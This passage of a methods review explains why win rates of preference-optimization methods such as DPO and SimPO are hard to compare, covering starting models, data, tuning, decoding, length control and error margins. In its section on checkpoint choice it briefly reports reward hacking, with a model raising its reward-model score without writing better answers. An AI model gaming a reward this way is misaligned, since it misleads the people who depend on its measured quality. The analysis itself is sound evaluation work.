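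A similar gap exists inside the SimPO paper, between the fine-tuned models of the Base set-ups and the chat models of the Instruct set-ups.

| Model family | Method | LC, Base | LC, Instruct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 8.4 | 17.1 | 8.7 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 11.7 |
| Mistral-7B | SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 6.2 | 26.0 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 18.2 | 40.3 | 22.1 |
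| Llama-3-8B | SimPO | 22.0 | 44.7 | 22.7 |

Even without extra training, the Llama chat model outscored all nine models trained from the Base version. Changing the set-up moved DPO's score by 22.1 points, compared with about 4 points for switching from DPO to SimPO.

The companies have not fully disclosed how they trained these chat models. Meng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models had only supervised fine-tuning or also RLHF. An "SFT" row in an Instruct set-up may therefore describe a model that has already been through preference optimization, in which case the gain in the next row comes from a further round of it.

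The amount of fine-tuning data probably doesn't explain the chat models' advantage. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on seven portions of UltraChat, from 1 percent (2,079 conversations) to all 207,865, and then applied each preference optimization method to every version. With 5 to 10 percent of the conversations, most methods reached at least 95 percent of their full-data score, so more of the same data would have done little for the Base models.

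The starting model can also change the gap between two methods. Qu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on the same data. DPO led CPO by 8.0 points on Llama but by only 0.7 on Qwen, a change large enough to interpret. SimPO went from 0.5 points ahead of DPO on Llama to 0.4 behind on Qwen, but leads of that size are too small to interpret.

### The preference data

Training pairs can come from a fixed dataset such as UltraFeedback, which contains responses that other models wrote in advance, or from the starting model itself. In the second case, a reward model labels responses sampled from the starting model, so the loss compares answers that model would plausibly give. Meng and colleagues used fixed pairs in their Base set-ups and regenerated pairs in their Instruct set-ups. The differences between Base and Instruct results in the table above therefore reflect both a better starting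 model and different data, and the two effects can't be separated using the table alone.

Jin and colleagues provide a rough comparison with the loss held constant. They ran iterative DPO, which samples two responses per prompt, labels them, trains, and repeats with the updated model. From the Mistral base model it scored 18.9 percent LC, against the 15.1 they copied for DPO on fixed pairs. The difference could easily be ordinary variation between laboratories rather than a benefit of regenerated data, because Zhou and colleagues got 20.6 for DPO from a very similar starting model. From Mistral-7B-Instruct, where both runs used regenerated pairs, iterative DPO scored 20.4 and the copied DPO result is 26.8. One difference is that the copied run, by Meng and colleagues, used the best and worst of five responses, which gives a clearer contrast than two random ones. The usual name for regenerated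 pairs, "on-policy data", is too vague to predict a score from.

The reward model that labels the responses has a larger and better documented effect. Jin and colleagues trained three versions of their method, LARPO, once with labels from LLM-Blender and once with labels from FsfairX, a stronger reward model. The contrastive version compares the best response with several rejected ones at once, LambdaRank compares every pair in a ranked list, and ListMLE fits the order of the whole list. The table gives their LC win rates.

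| LARPO loss | Base, LLM-Blender | Base, FsfairX | Instruct, LLM-Blender | Instruct, FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 31.6 | 41.5 | 32.7 | 43.0 |
| LambdaRank | 34.9 | 35.8 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| ListMLE | 31.1 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 39.6 |

Better labels raised the contrastive version's win rate by about 10 points from both starting models. They also changed which loss was best on the Base model, where LambdaRank led the contrastive loss by 3.3 points with the weaker labels but trailed it by 5.7 with the stronger ones. Switching from PairRM to ArmoRM labels similarly raised SimPO's win rate with Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 9 points, twice SimPO's original lead over DPO.

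The number of responses per prompt matters too. In their main results, Jin and colleagues gave LARPO ten responses per prompt and iterative DPO two, and LambdaRank led iterative DPO by 12.5 points on Mistral-7B-Instruct. In a separate study of the losses, the lead was 3.9 points. Every method in that study used the stronger reward model, and the numbers of responses were closer, at four and two. Because several things changed at once, it isn't possible to say how much of the original lead came from the extra responses. But a survey that attributed all 12.5 points to using a ranking loss instead of a pairwise one would be claiming far more than the closer comparison supports.

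(They also searched over sampling temperatures from 0.8 to 1.2. Those temperatures are for generating the training responses and have nothing to do with how the finished model answers the benchmark, although a compiler skimming the appendix could easily confuse them.)

Papers sometimes describe their training data inconsistently. The main text of Qi and colleagues' paper describes training the Qwen model on Anthropic-HH, but the appendix with the AlpacaEval results describes a run on UltraFeedback. Because the UltraFeedback description appears alongside the results, a compiler should record that dataset and note the discrepancy.

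### Tuning

DPO has one coefficient of its own, $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Qu and colleagues trained DPO from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with five values of $\beta$, leaving everything else alone. They did the same for three methods that adjust $\beta$ during training, where the value is only the initial one. β-DPO sets it from the reward gaps in recent training pairs, ε-DPO perturbs it to reduce dependence on a fixed value, and LSC-DPO is their own method. These are the LC win rates:

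| Value of β | DPO | β-DPO | ε-DPO | LSC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2 | 16.6 | 19.6 | 22.7 |
| 0.05 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 15.6 | 19.6 |
| 0.10 | 8.7 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 19.1 |
| 0.30 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 15.3 |
| 0.80 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 15.2 |

DPO's win rate falls by 10.5 points when β is raised from 0.01 to 0.10, and at 0.80 DPO does no better than the starting model, which scored 6.8. The main results in the same paper compare eleven methods on this starting model, and in 42 of the 55 possible pairs the two methods are less than 10.5 points apart.

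The loss function explains why. Let $m$ be the amount by which training has separated the two log-ratios in a pair, so that $m = \log R(y_w) - \log R(y_l)$. The pair's influence on the next update is proportional to

$$\sigma(-\beta m).$$

At the first step, $m$ is zero and this weight is 0.5 for any $\beta$. When $m$ reaches 10, the weight is still 0.48 if $\beta$ is 0.01, but 0.27 if $\beta$ is 0.10 and about 0.0003 if $\beta$ is 0.80. With a large $\beta$, a pair has almost no further effect on training after a small change in the model's probabilities.

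A value of 0.10 is an ordinary choice. Qu and colleagues used it as the initial value in their own Anthropic-HH experiments, and it is one of the three values that Meng and colleagues tried for DPO. But running the whole comparison at 0.10 would put LSC-DPO 10.4 points ahead of DPO, compared with 3.5 in the better-tuned comparison. It would also put β-DPO 2.1 points ahead of DPO instead of 2.6 points behind.

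The experiment covers only one starting model and one learning rate, and a different learning rate might recover some of the score lost at higher values of $\beta$. DPO's score was still rising as $\beta$ fell to 0.01, the lowest value in either paper's search, so its best setting on this model may be lower. A small $\beta$ is not always best, however. Meng and colleagues found that smaller values helped on the Mistral base model, but that a large value, such as 10, worked better in some other set-ups, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct. (SimPO's $\beta$ multiplies an average per token, so its usual values of 2.0 to 2.5 can't be compared with DPO's.)

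Most papers state that they tuned their baselines, but the effort often differs between methods. Meng and colleagues, who are unusually open about this, searched four learning rates for every method. They also tried three settings of DPO's own coefficient and up to twelve combinations of SimPO's two. CPO and KTO also had three settings, R-DPO had up to twelve, and SLiC-HF had up to sixteen.

Trying more settings tends to raise a method's best score by chance alone. Suppose every setting were equally good and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of three would exceed the true score by 0.8 points on average, and the best of twelve by 1.6. SimPO's wider search would therefore give it an advantage of 0.8 points, which is too small to account for leads of 3.8 to 6.4. The more serious risk is that a narrow search misses a method's good settings altogether, as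 a DPO search starting at 0.05 would have done in the table above.

SimPO's results also depend on its own settings. Its target margin, $\gamma$, worked best at 1.6 on the Mistral base model and at 0.3 on Mistral-7B-Instruct, the two ends of the range Meng and colleagues searched. With $\gamma$ at zero, SimPO's score on the base model fell from 21.5 to 16.8, cutting its lead over DPO from 6.4 points to 1.7. Copying the margin from one set-up to another may therefore produce a noticeably worse model that is still labelled SimPO.

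Using identical settings for every method does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Qu and colleagues used one learning rate for all methods, whereas Meng and colleagues chose one for each. The two papers report nearly the same score for DPO starting from the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, but Qu and colleagues' scores for ORPO and IPO are each 5.8 points lower, which puts ORPO slightly below its starting model. One possible reason is that their learning rate suits DPO but not the other two methods.

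Choosing a checkpoint is also a form of tuning. Qi and colleagues report AlpacaEval results from step 150 of training because later checkpoints scored lower on it, even though the reward model's score for DPPO kept rising, from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450. They interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score higher on the reward model without writing better answers. Because they used AlpacaEval both to choose the checkpoint and to test it, the 80.9 is probably a little high. Qu and colleagues reduced this risk by first narrowing down LSC-DPO's settings on a separate set of Anthropic-HH prompts.

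### Comparing methods with equal tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues aimed to compare the losses with the other ingredients held constant. Every method started from the same fine-tuned model and trained on the same fixed pairs. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each method, then compared the best results. For TL;DR summarization, they used Llama 3.2 3B and had GPT-4o judge 500 examples. For UltraChat and UltraFeedback, they used Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. They then repeated the UltraFeedback experiment with Mistral 7B and tested mathematical reasoning with Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B.

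Two of the methods first needed changes. ORPO and a related method, ASFT, normally combine fine-tuning and preference learning in a single stage, and neither has a $\beta$. Both score a response by its log-odds,

$$r^{\text{odds}}(y) = \log \frac{p(y)}{1 - p(y)},$$

where $p(y)$ is the model's probability for the response, adjusted for length. The preference part of ASFT's loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r^{\text{odds}}(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-r^{\text{odds}}(y_l)\big).$$

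The logistic function turns log-odds into a probability, so this simplifies to $-\log p(y_w) - \log(1 - p(y_l))$. The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, which the full ASFT loss therefore counts twice. Gorbatovski and colleagues show that ORPO's preference loss contains the same term along with a correction. They reasoned that the extra copy was unnecessary, moved fine-tuning into a separate first stage, and multiplied the log-odds by a $\beta$. Both changes improved the two methods.

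The methods could then be sorted by two design choices, how the loss scores a response and whether it compares the two responses directly.

| Score for a response | Pairwise: uses the difference between the two scores | Pointwise: raises one score and lowers the other separately |
|---|---|---|
| Probability relative to the frozen copy | DPO, IPO | NCA, Cal-DPO, APO-Zero |
| Log-odds | ORPO | ASFT |

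SimPO is also pairwise. It uses no frozen copy, but the researchers treat it as if it used one that gave every response the same probability.

After tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse. The score made little difference, but pairwise losses still did better than pointwise ones on both instruction following and mathematics.

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this to biases tied to particular prompts. In an invented example with $\beta$ at 1, a model gives the preferred response a score of 1 and the rejected one a score of 0. The pairwise loss is $-\log \sigma(1)$, or 0.31, and the pointwise loss is 1.01. If the prompt instead raises every response's score by 3, the scores become 4 and 3. The pairwise loss is unchanged because the difference is still 1, but the pointwise loss rises to 3.07. Pointwise training will therefore adjust the model to reduce an offset that has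 no bearing on which response is better.

They also found that the methods differ mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty for the model. The differences largely disappear on easier and harder tasks, so a tie on an easy summarization task is weak evidence that two losses are equally good in general.

This is the strongest evidence here about the losses themselves, and it counts against most of the superiority claims that surveys repeat. It fits Lambert's view that the algorithm matters far less than the model and the data. Meng and colleagues also report that many DPO variants did no better than DPO in their experiments, though they say SimPO did. They trained ORPO, too, from a fine-tuned model, because that worked better than starting from the pretrained one.

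A defender of ORPO could object that a two-stage version with an added coefficient is a different method, since ORPO's appeal is that it needs no separate fine-tuning stage. The objection is fair when choosing which published recipe to follow, but weaker when judging whether ORPO's loss is better than DPO's, so a survey should specify which question it is addressing. The study also uses only fixed pairs, so it doesn't show how the losses compare when the model keeps generating new data, and its eight losses do not include KTO.

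### Decoding

At temperature $T$, a program raises each possible next token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token. If the model gives one token a probability of 90 percent and another 10 percent, the program picks the second 8 percent of the time at temperature 0.9 and about 1 percent of the time at 0.5. Over several hundred tokens, this difference can produce quite different answers from the same model.

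The AlpacaEval 2 results of Meng and colleagues come from three temperatures:

| Set-up | Temperature | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Base | 0.7 | Follows Zephyr |
| Mistral, Instruct | 0.5 | Follows Snorkel's DPO-trained Mistral |
| Llama 3, Base | 0.9 | Best for DPO among 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 |
| Llama 3, Instruct | 0.9 | Same value as the Base set-up |

All methods within a set-up share a temperature, so differences between them are easier to trust than differences between set-ups. The search for the Llama Base temperature used only DPO models, so any advantage from that choice would have gone to DPO, and the choice can't have created SimPO's lead. On Arena-Hard the same models answered with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so a difference in a method's rank between the two benchmarks may come from the decoding as well as the prompts.

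The wrong temperature can lower a model's win rate by as much as the gap between two methods. For example, the DPO model of Rafailov and colleagues lost 5 points on news articles at a slightly higher temperature.

A shared temperature may still affect a trained model and its starting model unequally, because training often makes a model more certain of its next token. In one run, Qi and colleagues found that the 20 most likely tokens held 99.4 percent of the probability at the start of training and 99.9 percent after 100 steps. If the likelier of two tokens has a probability of 99 percent instead of 90, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 has little effect, since it only reduces the other token's probability from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. A high temperature could therefore hurt the starting model more than the trained one and make the training look more effective than it was.

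A cap on response length can also affect some methods more than others. Meng and colleagues found that CPO's responses were on average 50 percent longer than SimPO's, so a cap long enough for all of SimPO's responses could still cut off some of CPO's. Survey compilers should record the cap along with the temperature, and treat an unreported value as unknown even if the benchmark has a default.

### Raw and length-controlled columns

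AlpacaEval 2 produces a raw and a length-controlled win rate from the same judgments, and surveys sometimes report one without saying which. The ranking of methods can depend on which one is used. These results from Meng and colleagues are for Mistral-7B-Instruct and include each method's rank among the nine they trained.

| Method | LC win rate | LC rank | Raw win rate | Raw rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
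| SimPO | 32.1 | 1 | 34.8 | 1 |
| R-DPO | 27.3 | 2 | 24.5 | 7 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 3 | 24.9 | 3 (tied) |
| CPO | 23.8 | 8 | 28.8 | 2 |

R-DPO and CPO swap order when win rates are corrected for length. R-DPO adds a term to DPO's loss to discourage the model from exploiting length, and CPO tends to produce long answers, so the correction should help R-DPO and hurt CPO. CPO also ranks lower after the correction with another starting model. In the Qwen3-8B results of Qu and colleagues, it ranks second of eleven methods by raw win rate and seventh by LC win rate.

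The two columns can also give different estimates of how much training helped. The untrained Qwen model in the study by Qi and colleagues wrote very long answers, and GRPO made them 44 percent shorter on average. Its LC win rate rose by 17.7 points, from 59.4 to 77.1, but its raw win rate rose by only 2.8, from 69.4 to 72.2. The judge chose the trained model's actual answers only slightly more often than it had chosen the untrained model's, while the regression predicts a large improvement if the answers had been as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. DPPO's lead over GRPO is 3.9 points in LC win rate and 7.7 in raw win rate.

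A survey should report both raw and length-controlled (LC) win rates where it can. If a paper reports only one, its result doesn't belong in the column for the other. Otherwise, CPO's raw win rate of 28.8% might be listed above DPO's LC win rate of 26.8%, making CPO look better under length control when it is 3 points worse.

### Which claims survive a mismatch

Each mismatch undermines some claims but not others. The table applies when both rows have the same judge, reference outputs and benchmark release.

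| What differs between the rows | One finished model is better than the other | One method is better than the other | A method improved its own starting model by a given amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Survives | Fails | Survives for that starting model |
| Preference data | Survives | Fails | Survives as the joint effect of method and data |
| Tuning | Survives | Fails unless both searches were adequate | Survives for the settings used |
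| Decoding | Survives only for the models as each paper ran them | Fails if the effect could be as large as the gap | Survives if the scores before and after share the settings |
| Raw or LC win rate | Fails | Fails | Survives if both scores are of the same kind |

Claims about finished models are the hardiest. Claims about methods, the ones surveys most often want to make, fail in nearly every row.

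Comparing gains over the starting model, instead of raw scores, removes most of the difference in level. DPO's LC win rates in the two Llama set-ups of Meng and colleagues are 22.1 points apart, but its gains, 12.0 and 14.3 points, differ by only 2.3. A survey is much more useful if it prints the starting model's score next to every result.

The gain still depends on the starting model and the data it was trained on. R-DPO beats DPO in both Mistral set-ups, but a survey that took R-DPO's gain from the Base set-up (9.0 points) and DPO's from the Instruct set-up (9.7) would rank DPO first. SLiC-HF gained 6.1 points over the Llama base model and just 0.9 over the chat model, so a table could not list a single gain for it.

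Comparisons of gains also depend on the scale. SimPO raised the Llama base model's win rate by 15.8 percentage points and the chat model's by 18.7, so the chat model appears to have gained more. In log-odds, which measure differences in strength under the Bradley–Terry model, the base model gained more, 1.45 against 0.83. Neither scale is clearly the right one for comparing training methods.

Subtracting the starting model's score doesn't correct for poor tuning either. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, DPO's gain over its starting model was 12.4 points with $\beta$ at 0.01, 1.9 at 0.10, and slightly below zero at 0.80. The starting model's score can also be uncertain. Meng and colleagues report 17.1 percent LC for Mistral-7B-Instruct, while Jin and colleagues list 21.1 in one of their tables for what appears to be the same model. Different decoding or a different judge configuration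 could explain the difference. SimPO's gain on this model is 15.0 points with the first figure and would be 11.0 with the second.

To compare two methods, a compiler should therefore take the difference between them from a paper in which both were trained from the same starting model on the same data, and check how widely each method's settings were searched.

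## Putting an error margin on the gap between two rows

Even when two methods share a starting model, data, judge and decoding settings, one can have a higher win rate by chance. Four sources of random error determine how large a gap chance could produce.

| Source | What would differ if researchers repeated the experiment | In the usual standard error? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The benchmark would contain other, equally suitable prompts | Yes | More prompts |
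| Response sampling | The model would give different answers to the same prompts | Yes | Several responses per prompt |
| Judge runs | The judge would reach different verdicts on the same answers | Yes | Several judge runs |
| Training seed | Training would start or shuffle the data differently and produce a different model | No | Several training runs |

A standard error estimates how far a score would typically move under such repetition. AlpacaEval's program calculates one from how much the verdicts vary from prompt to prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains that this variation already includes the luck of each answer, because luck on one prompt is independent of luck on the next. The same is true of random variation in the judge's verdict on the same answers. But a training seed produces one model that answers every prompt, so a lucky seed can raise the whole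 score without making the verdicts more varied.

Wang also criticises benchmarks that report only the spread of scores over repeated runs. All the runs use the same prompts, so that spread leaves out the error from the choice of prompts.

### The arithmetic for two rows

If every verdict is a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate $W$ (as a fraction) on $N$ prompts is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{W(1-W)}{N}}.$$

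A win rate of 25 percent on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.53 percentage points. If two such rows are independent, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{1.53^2 + 1.53^2}$, or about 2.16 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of about 4.2 points, so a smaller gap could easily be due to chance.

On AlpacaEval, the margin is 4.9 points for two rows near 50 percent and 2.1 points for two rows near 5 percent. On Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, it is 5.4 points at 25 percent. Checking whether the two rows' 95 percent intervals overlap, as readers sometimes do instead, is too strict. At 25 percent on AlpacaEval, the intervals stop overlapping only when the gap reaches 6.0 points.

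Graded verdicts usually shrink the error. If the judge gives each prompt a score $q$ between 0 and 1, the variance falls from $W(1-W)$ to

$$W(1-W) - \text{average of } q(1-q).$$

Suppose a model wins 15 percent of prompts, ties 20 percent and loses the rest. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate is still 25 percent, but the standard error falls from 1.5 to 1.3 points, and the margin on a difference falls from 4.2 to 3.6. Arena-Hard's scoring can have the opposite effect because it counts strong preferences three times. A few decisive verdicts then determine much of the score, as if the benchmark had fewer prompts.

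The yes-or-no formula also gives an upper limit that readers can use to check published errors. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) lists 16 raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with their standard errors. It appears to use yes-or-no verdicts, since every win rate equals a whole number of wins out of 805 and 14 of the errors match the formula. The other two don't. A Llama 3 model trained with SelectiveDPO has a win rate of 30.4 percent and a listed error of 1.76 points, but the largest possible error at that win rate is 1.62. For the MixDPO model, the listed error is 0.92 points but the formula gives 1.70, so anyone who used the listed figure would be far too confident in the model's score.

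The symbol ± can also mean different things. The column that *ConfPO* (2025) labels "STD", for standard deviation, contains ordinary standard errors, such as 1.3 points for a win rate of 16.0 percent, which matches the formula. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), ± is the standard deviation over four training seeds, so it leaves out the error from the choice of prompts. *ConfPO* also gives an Arena-Hard estimate of 5.8 with an interval from 6.0 to 8.0, which doesn't contain it. The interval would fit 6.9, the figure for the same method in the appendix of the SimPO paper.

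### Applying the margin to published rows

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 propose new loss functions, trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with each, and tested the best ones on AlpacaEval 2. They chose one loss function, DiscoPOP, as their main result and reported a raw win rate of 13.21 percent, compared with 11.23 percent for DPO. The table compares several of their rows with their own DPO model, treating the rows as independent.

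| Method | Raw win rate | Standard error | Lead over DPO | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.23 | 0.97 | None | None |
| DPO, model released by Hugging Face | 11.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 2.73 |
| KTO | 12.57 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 2.73 |
| DiscoPOP | 13.21 | 1.02 | 1.98 | 2.76 |
| AQFL (new loss) | 13.63 | 1.05 | 2.40 | 2.80 |
| PADLL (new loss) | 14.07 | 1.04 | 2.84 | 2.79 |
| PFL (new loss) | 8.15 | 0.83 | −3.08 | 2.50 |

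DiscoPOP's lead is within the margin. PADLL's is just outside it, but PADLL is the best of seven new losses, so its lead should be judged against a wider margin. The commonly used Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent error rate by the number of comparisons. With seven comparisons, the margin grows to 3.8 points. PADLL's lead falls within that margin, and so does PFL's deficit, which also exceeds the ordinary one.

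Lu and colleagues also report errors for LC win rates, such as 0.66 points for DPO, but these are too small to use in the calculation. When they left the instruction term out of the length regression in a separate test on summaries, all the LC errors were 0.00, while the raw errors were between 1.05 and 1.54 points. Without that term, the regression predicts the same score for every prompt when the length difference is set to zero. The published LC error therefore seems to measure only how much the predictions vary across prompts, and to ignore uncertainty in the regression's coefficients. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) reports a raw error of 1.46 points and an LC error of 0.10 for the same DPO model.

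A better method is to redraw the prompts many times and refit the regression each time. Readers who have only the published table can use the yes-or-no formula as a rough substitute. Applied to the LC win rates of Meng and colleagues, it gives these margins for SimPO's lead over DPO:

| Set-up | SimPO's lead | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Base | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Mistral, Instruct | 5.3 | 4.4 |
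| Llama 3, Base | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3, Instruct | 4.4 | 4.8 |

Both Mistral leads exceed the margin, while both Llama leads fall slightly short of it. In the study by Lu and colleagues, graded verdicts made DPO's raw error 13 percent smaller than the formula predicts. A similar reduction here would shrink the margin enough for all four leads to exceed it, before allowing for variation between training seeds.

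### What per-prompt verdicts would add

These margins treat the rows as independent, but both models usually answer the same prompts. If a prompt is hard for one model, it is often hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels when researchers subtract one verdict from the other on each prompt. This is a paired comparison, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}(A-B) = \sqrt{\text{SE}(A)^2 + \text{SE}(B)^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}(A)\,\text{SE}(B)},$$

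where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' verdicts across prompts.

Suppose model A wins 225 of 805 prompts and model B wins 201, a lead of 3.0 points. The unpaired margin is 4.3. The paired margin depends on how many prompts only one of them wins:

| Prompts only A wins | Prompts only B wins | Paired 95% margin | Is the lead of 3.0 points clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 38 | 2.4 | Yes |
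| 137 | 113 | 3.8 | No |

The two win rates are the same in both rows, so a survey table can't show which case applies. A reader would need the verdict on each prompt to tell.

Wang measured paired errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the error of the difference is about the same as the error of one model's score. At a 25 percent win rate on 805 prompts, that would reduce the margin on the gap from 4.2 to 3.0 points. But Wang used tests with correct answers and did not check the result on judged win rates. Models that differ only in their loss function may be more alike than Wang's pairs, which would make the paired margin even smaller.

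Averaging several answers per prompt can reduce the error margin further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring near 50 percent need to differ by 11 points in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and only 2 to 4 in a paired one with averaged answers. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, random variation in the answers usually contributed more to the paired error than the choice of questions did. Meng and colleagues used temperatures in that range for most of their AlpacaEval results.

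Pairing can work across papers too, if they share the prompts, judge and reference outputs and release their verdicts.

### Ten judge runs on ten models

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measures how much of the uncertainty comes from the judge. Ten models from the Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen families answered each prompt in AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1 once, at temperature zero. Four judges then compared the stored answers with the benchmarks' usual reference outputs. Each judge ran ten times at temperature zero, with its model version fixed. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

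Between two runs, Gemini changed its verdict on 4.9 percent of comparisons on Arena-Hard and 5.3 percent on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, the verdict changed at least once in ten runs for only 12.5 percent of comparisons, and for those, two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time. Yorke reported a much higher test-retest disagreement, 21.2 percent, but used a closely matched pair of models and a different scoring method.

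These changes mostly cancelled out in the overall scores. Gemini's rankings had the same top model, top three and top five in all ten runs on both benchmarks. No model switched between winning and losing against the reference outputs. Lower down, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, with AlpacaEval win rates of 39.6 and 39.3 percent, swapped places in four of the ten runs.

Ayyagari then used a paired bootstrap to test whether each model was reliably ahead of the one ranked just below it. Each of the 20,000 draws took a random sample of the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and used one judge run for each prompt. Ayyagari counted two models as indistinguishable if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in fewer than 95 percent of the draws.

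| Judge | Verdicts changed, Arena-Hard (%) | Verdicts changed, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Indistinguishable neighbours, Arena-Hard | Indistinguishable neighbours, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.3 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6 | Not completed | 7 of 9 | Not completed |

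Haiku hardly ever changed a verdict, yet seven of its nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard remained unresolved, mainly because the number of prompts is limited. When Ayyagari removed the judge's random variation from the calculation, the number of unresolved pairs stayed the same in six of the seven completed tests and fell by one in the other. Rerunning the judge is therefore not enough to separate two close rows. Ayyagari concludes that Arena-Hard gaps below 3 points are not supported. This threshold depends on how close the tested models are, and papers that compare loss functions often test models closer together than these ten.

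The judge's random variation changed some rankings. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of all pairs of runs. Ayyagari did not disable the platform's caching, which can return a stored verdict instead of a new one, so the true rates of change may be higher. Caching could also explain part of Haiku's consistency.

Changing the judge altered the ranking more than rerunning the same judge did. On Arena-Hard, Kendall's correlation between Gemini's ranking and Sonnet 4.5's was 0.64, so they ordered about 8 of the 45 pairs of models differently. Between Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 it was 0.42, or about 13 pairs, which is not statistically significant with only ten models. Two runs of Gemini had an average correlation of 0.96.

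The low figures may partly reflect incomplete answers. Ayyagari capped answers at 2,048 tokens, which cut off about 13 percent of those on Arena-Hard, and judges may differ in how much they penalize an unfinished answer. The cap affected few answers on AlpacaEval, where the correlation between Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 was 0.96. But the benchmarks also use different prompts, so this doesn't prove that the cap caused the disagreement. Ayyagari could test this by regenerating the cut-off answers with a higher cap.

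### Variation between training seeds

Ayyagari's reruns and the usual standard error both treat the trained model as fixed, so they leave out the variation that comes from training it again. Most of the direct measurements of that variation come from accuracy tests, not win rates.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with several methods, using three seeds for each, and tested it on GSM8K. DPO scored between 48.2 and 49.6 percent, KTO between 48.9 and 53.2, and SimPO between 36.9 and 41.1. At first, different seeds had given the same DPO score, 51.18 percent, because the program that shuffled the training data ignored the seed and used the same order every time. A paper that reports no variation between seeds may have the same bug.

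Li also compared 20 methods, DPO and 19 alternatives, with five seeds each. DPO averaged 49.8 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which puts the 95 percent margin on the gap between two single DPO runs at 6.3 points. This margin may be unreliable, because 12 of the 20 methods ended training with identical losses for all five seeds, which suggests that the bug affected some of these runs. After a correction for 19 comparisons, no method did significantly better than DPO. ORPO came closest, with a lead of 4.1 points. SimPO was 11.5 points worse than DPO, but Li set SimPO's $\beta$ to 0.1, far below its usual range, so this result is weak evidence about how a well-tuned SimPO would perform.

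Other studies found less variation. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.3 to 0.5 points, and the proposed method beat ordinary DPO by 3.9 to 4.6 points. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, reports results from two seeds each for SimPO and KTO. Both SimPO models scored 57.2 percent, and the KTO models scored 47.8 and 50.3 percent. On one group of 200 questions, the two KTO models differed by 6.5 points.

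This variation matters more for the gap between two methods than for the improvement over a starting model, because that improvement is often much larger. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains models to describe a language model's internal activity in words, compared scores before and after DPO for five seeds. The main score rose by 0.089 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.010. Variation of that relative size is too small to explain the improvement, but it could easily reverse the order of two methods with nearly equal gains.

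A standard error from one trained model can mislead. In ordinary fine-tuning, *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) found that enlarging the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples changed a test score by 0.010, with a 95 percent interval that excluded zero. The interval accounted for variation from the choice of test items but not from the training run, and the effect disappeared after retraining with three new seeds.

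To include training in the margin, researchers can add its variance to the evaluation error:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{evaluation}}^2 + \frac{2s^2}{k}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $k$ is the number of training runs per method. Suppose the paired evaluation error is 1.5 points and each method has one run. The 95 percent margin is 3.1 points if $s$ is 0.4, and 6.3 points if $s$ is 2. Most surveys have only one run per method to work with, so they can't estimate $s$ from the table. Any margin they calculate from the win rates alone is probably too small.

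### Errors that more data cannot reduce

More prompts and more training runs reduce random error, but not the error from differences in set-up. With 100 times as many prompts, AlpacaEval's unpaired margin at 25 percent would fall from 4.2 points to 0.4. But a four-point shift between two judges, like the one Yorke measured, would still be about four points, and the smaller margin would make that false difference look more certain.

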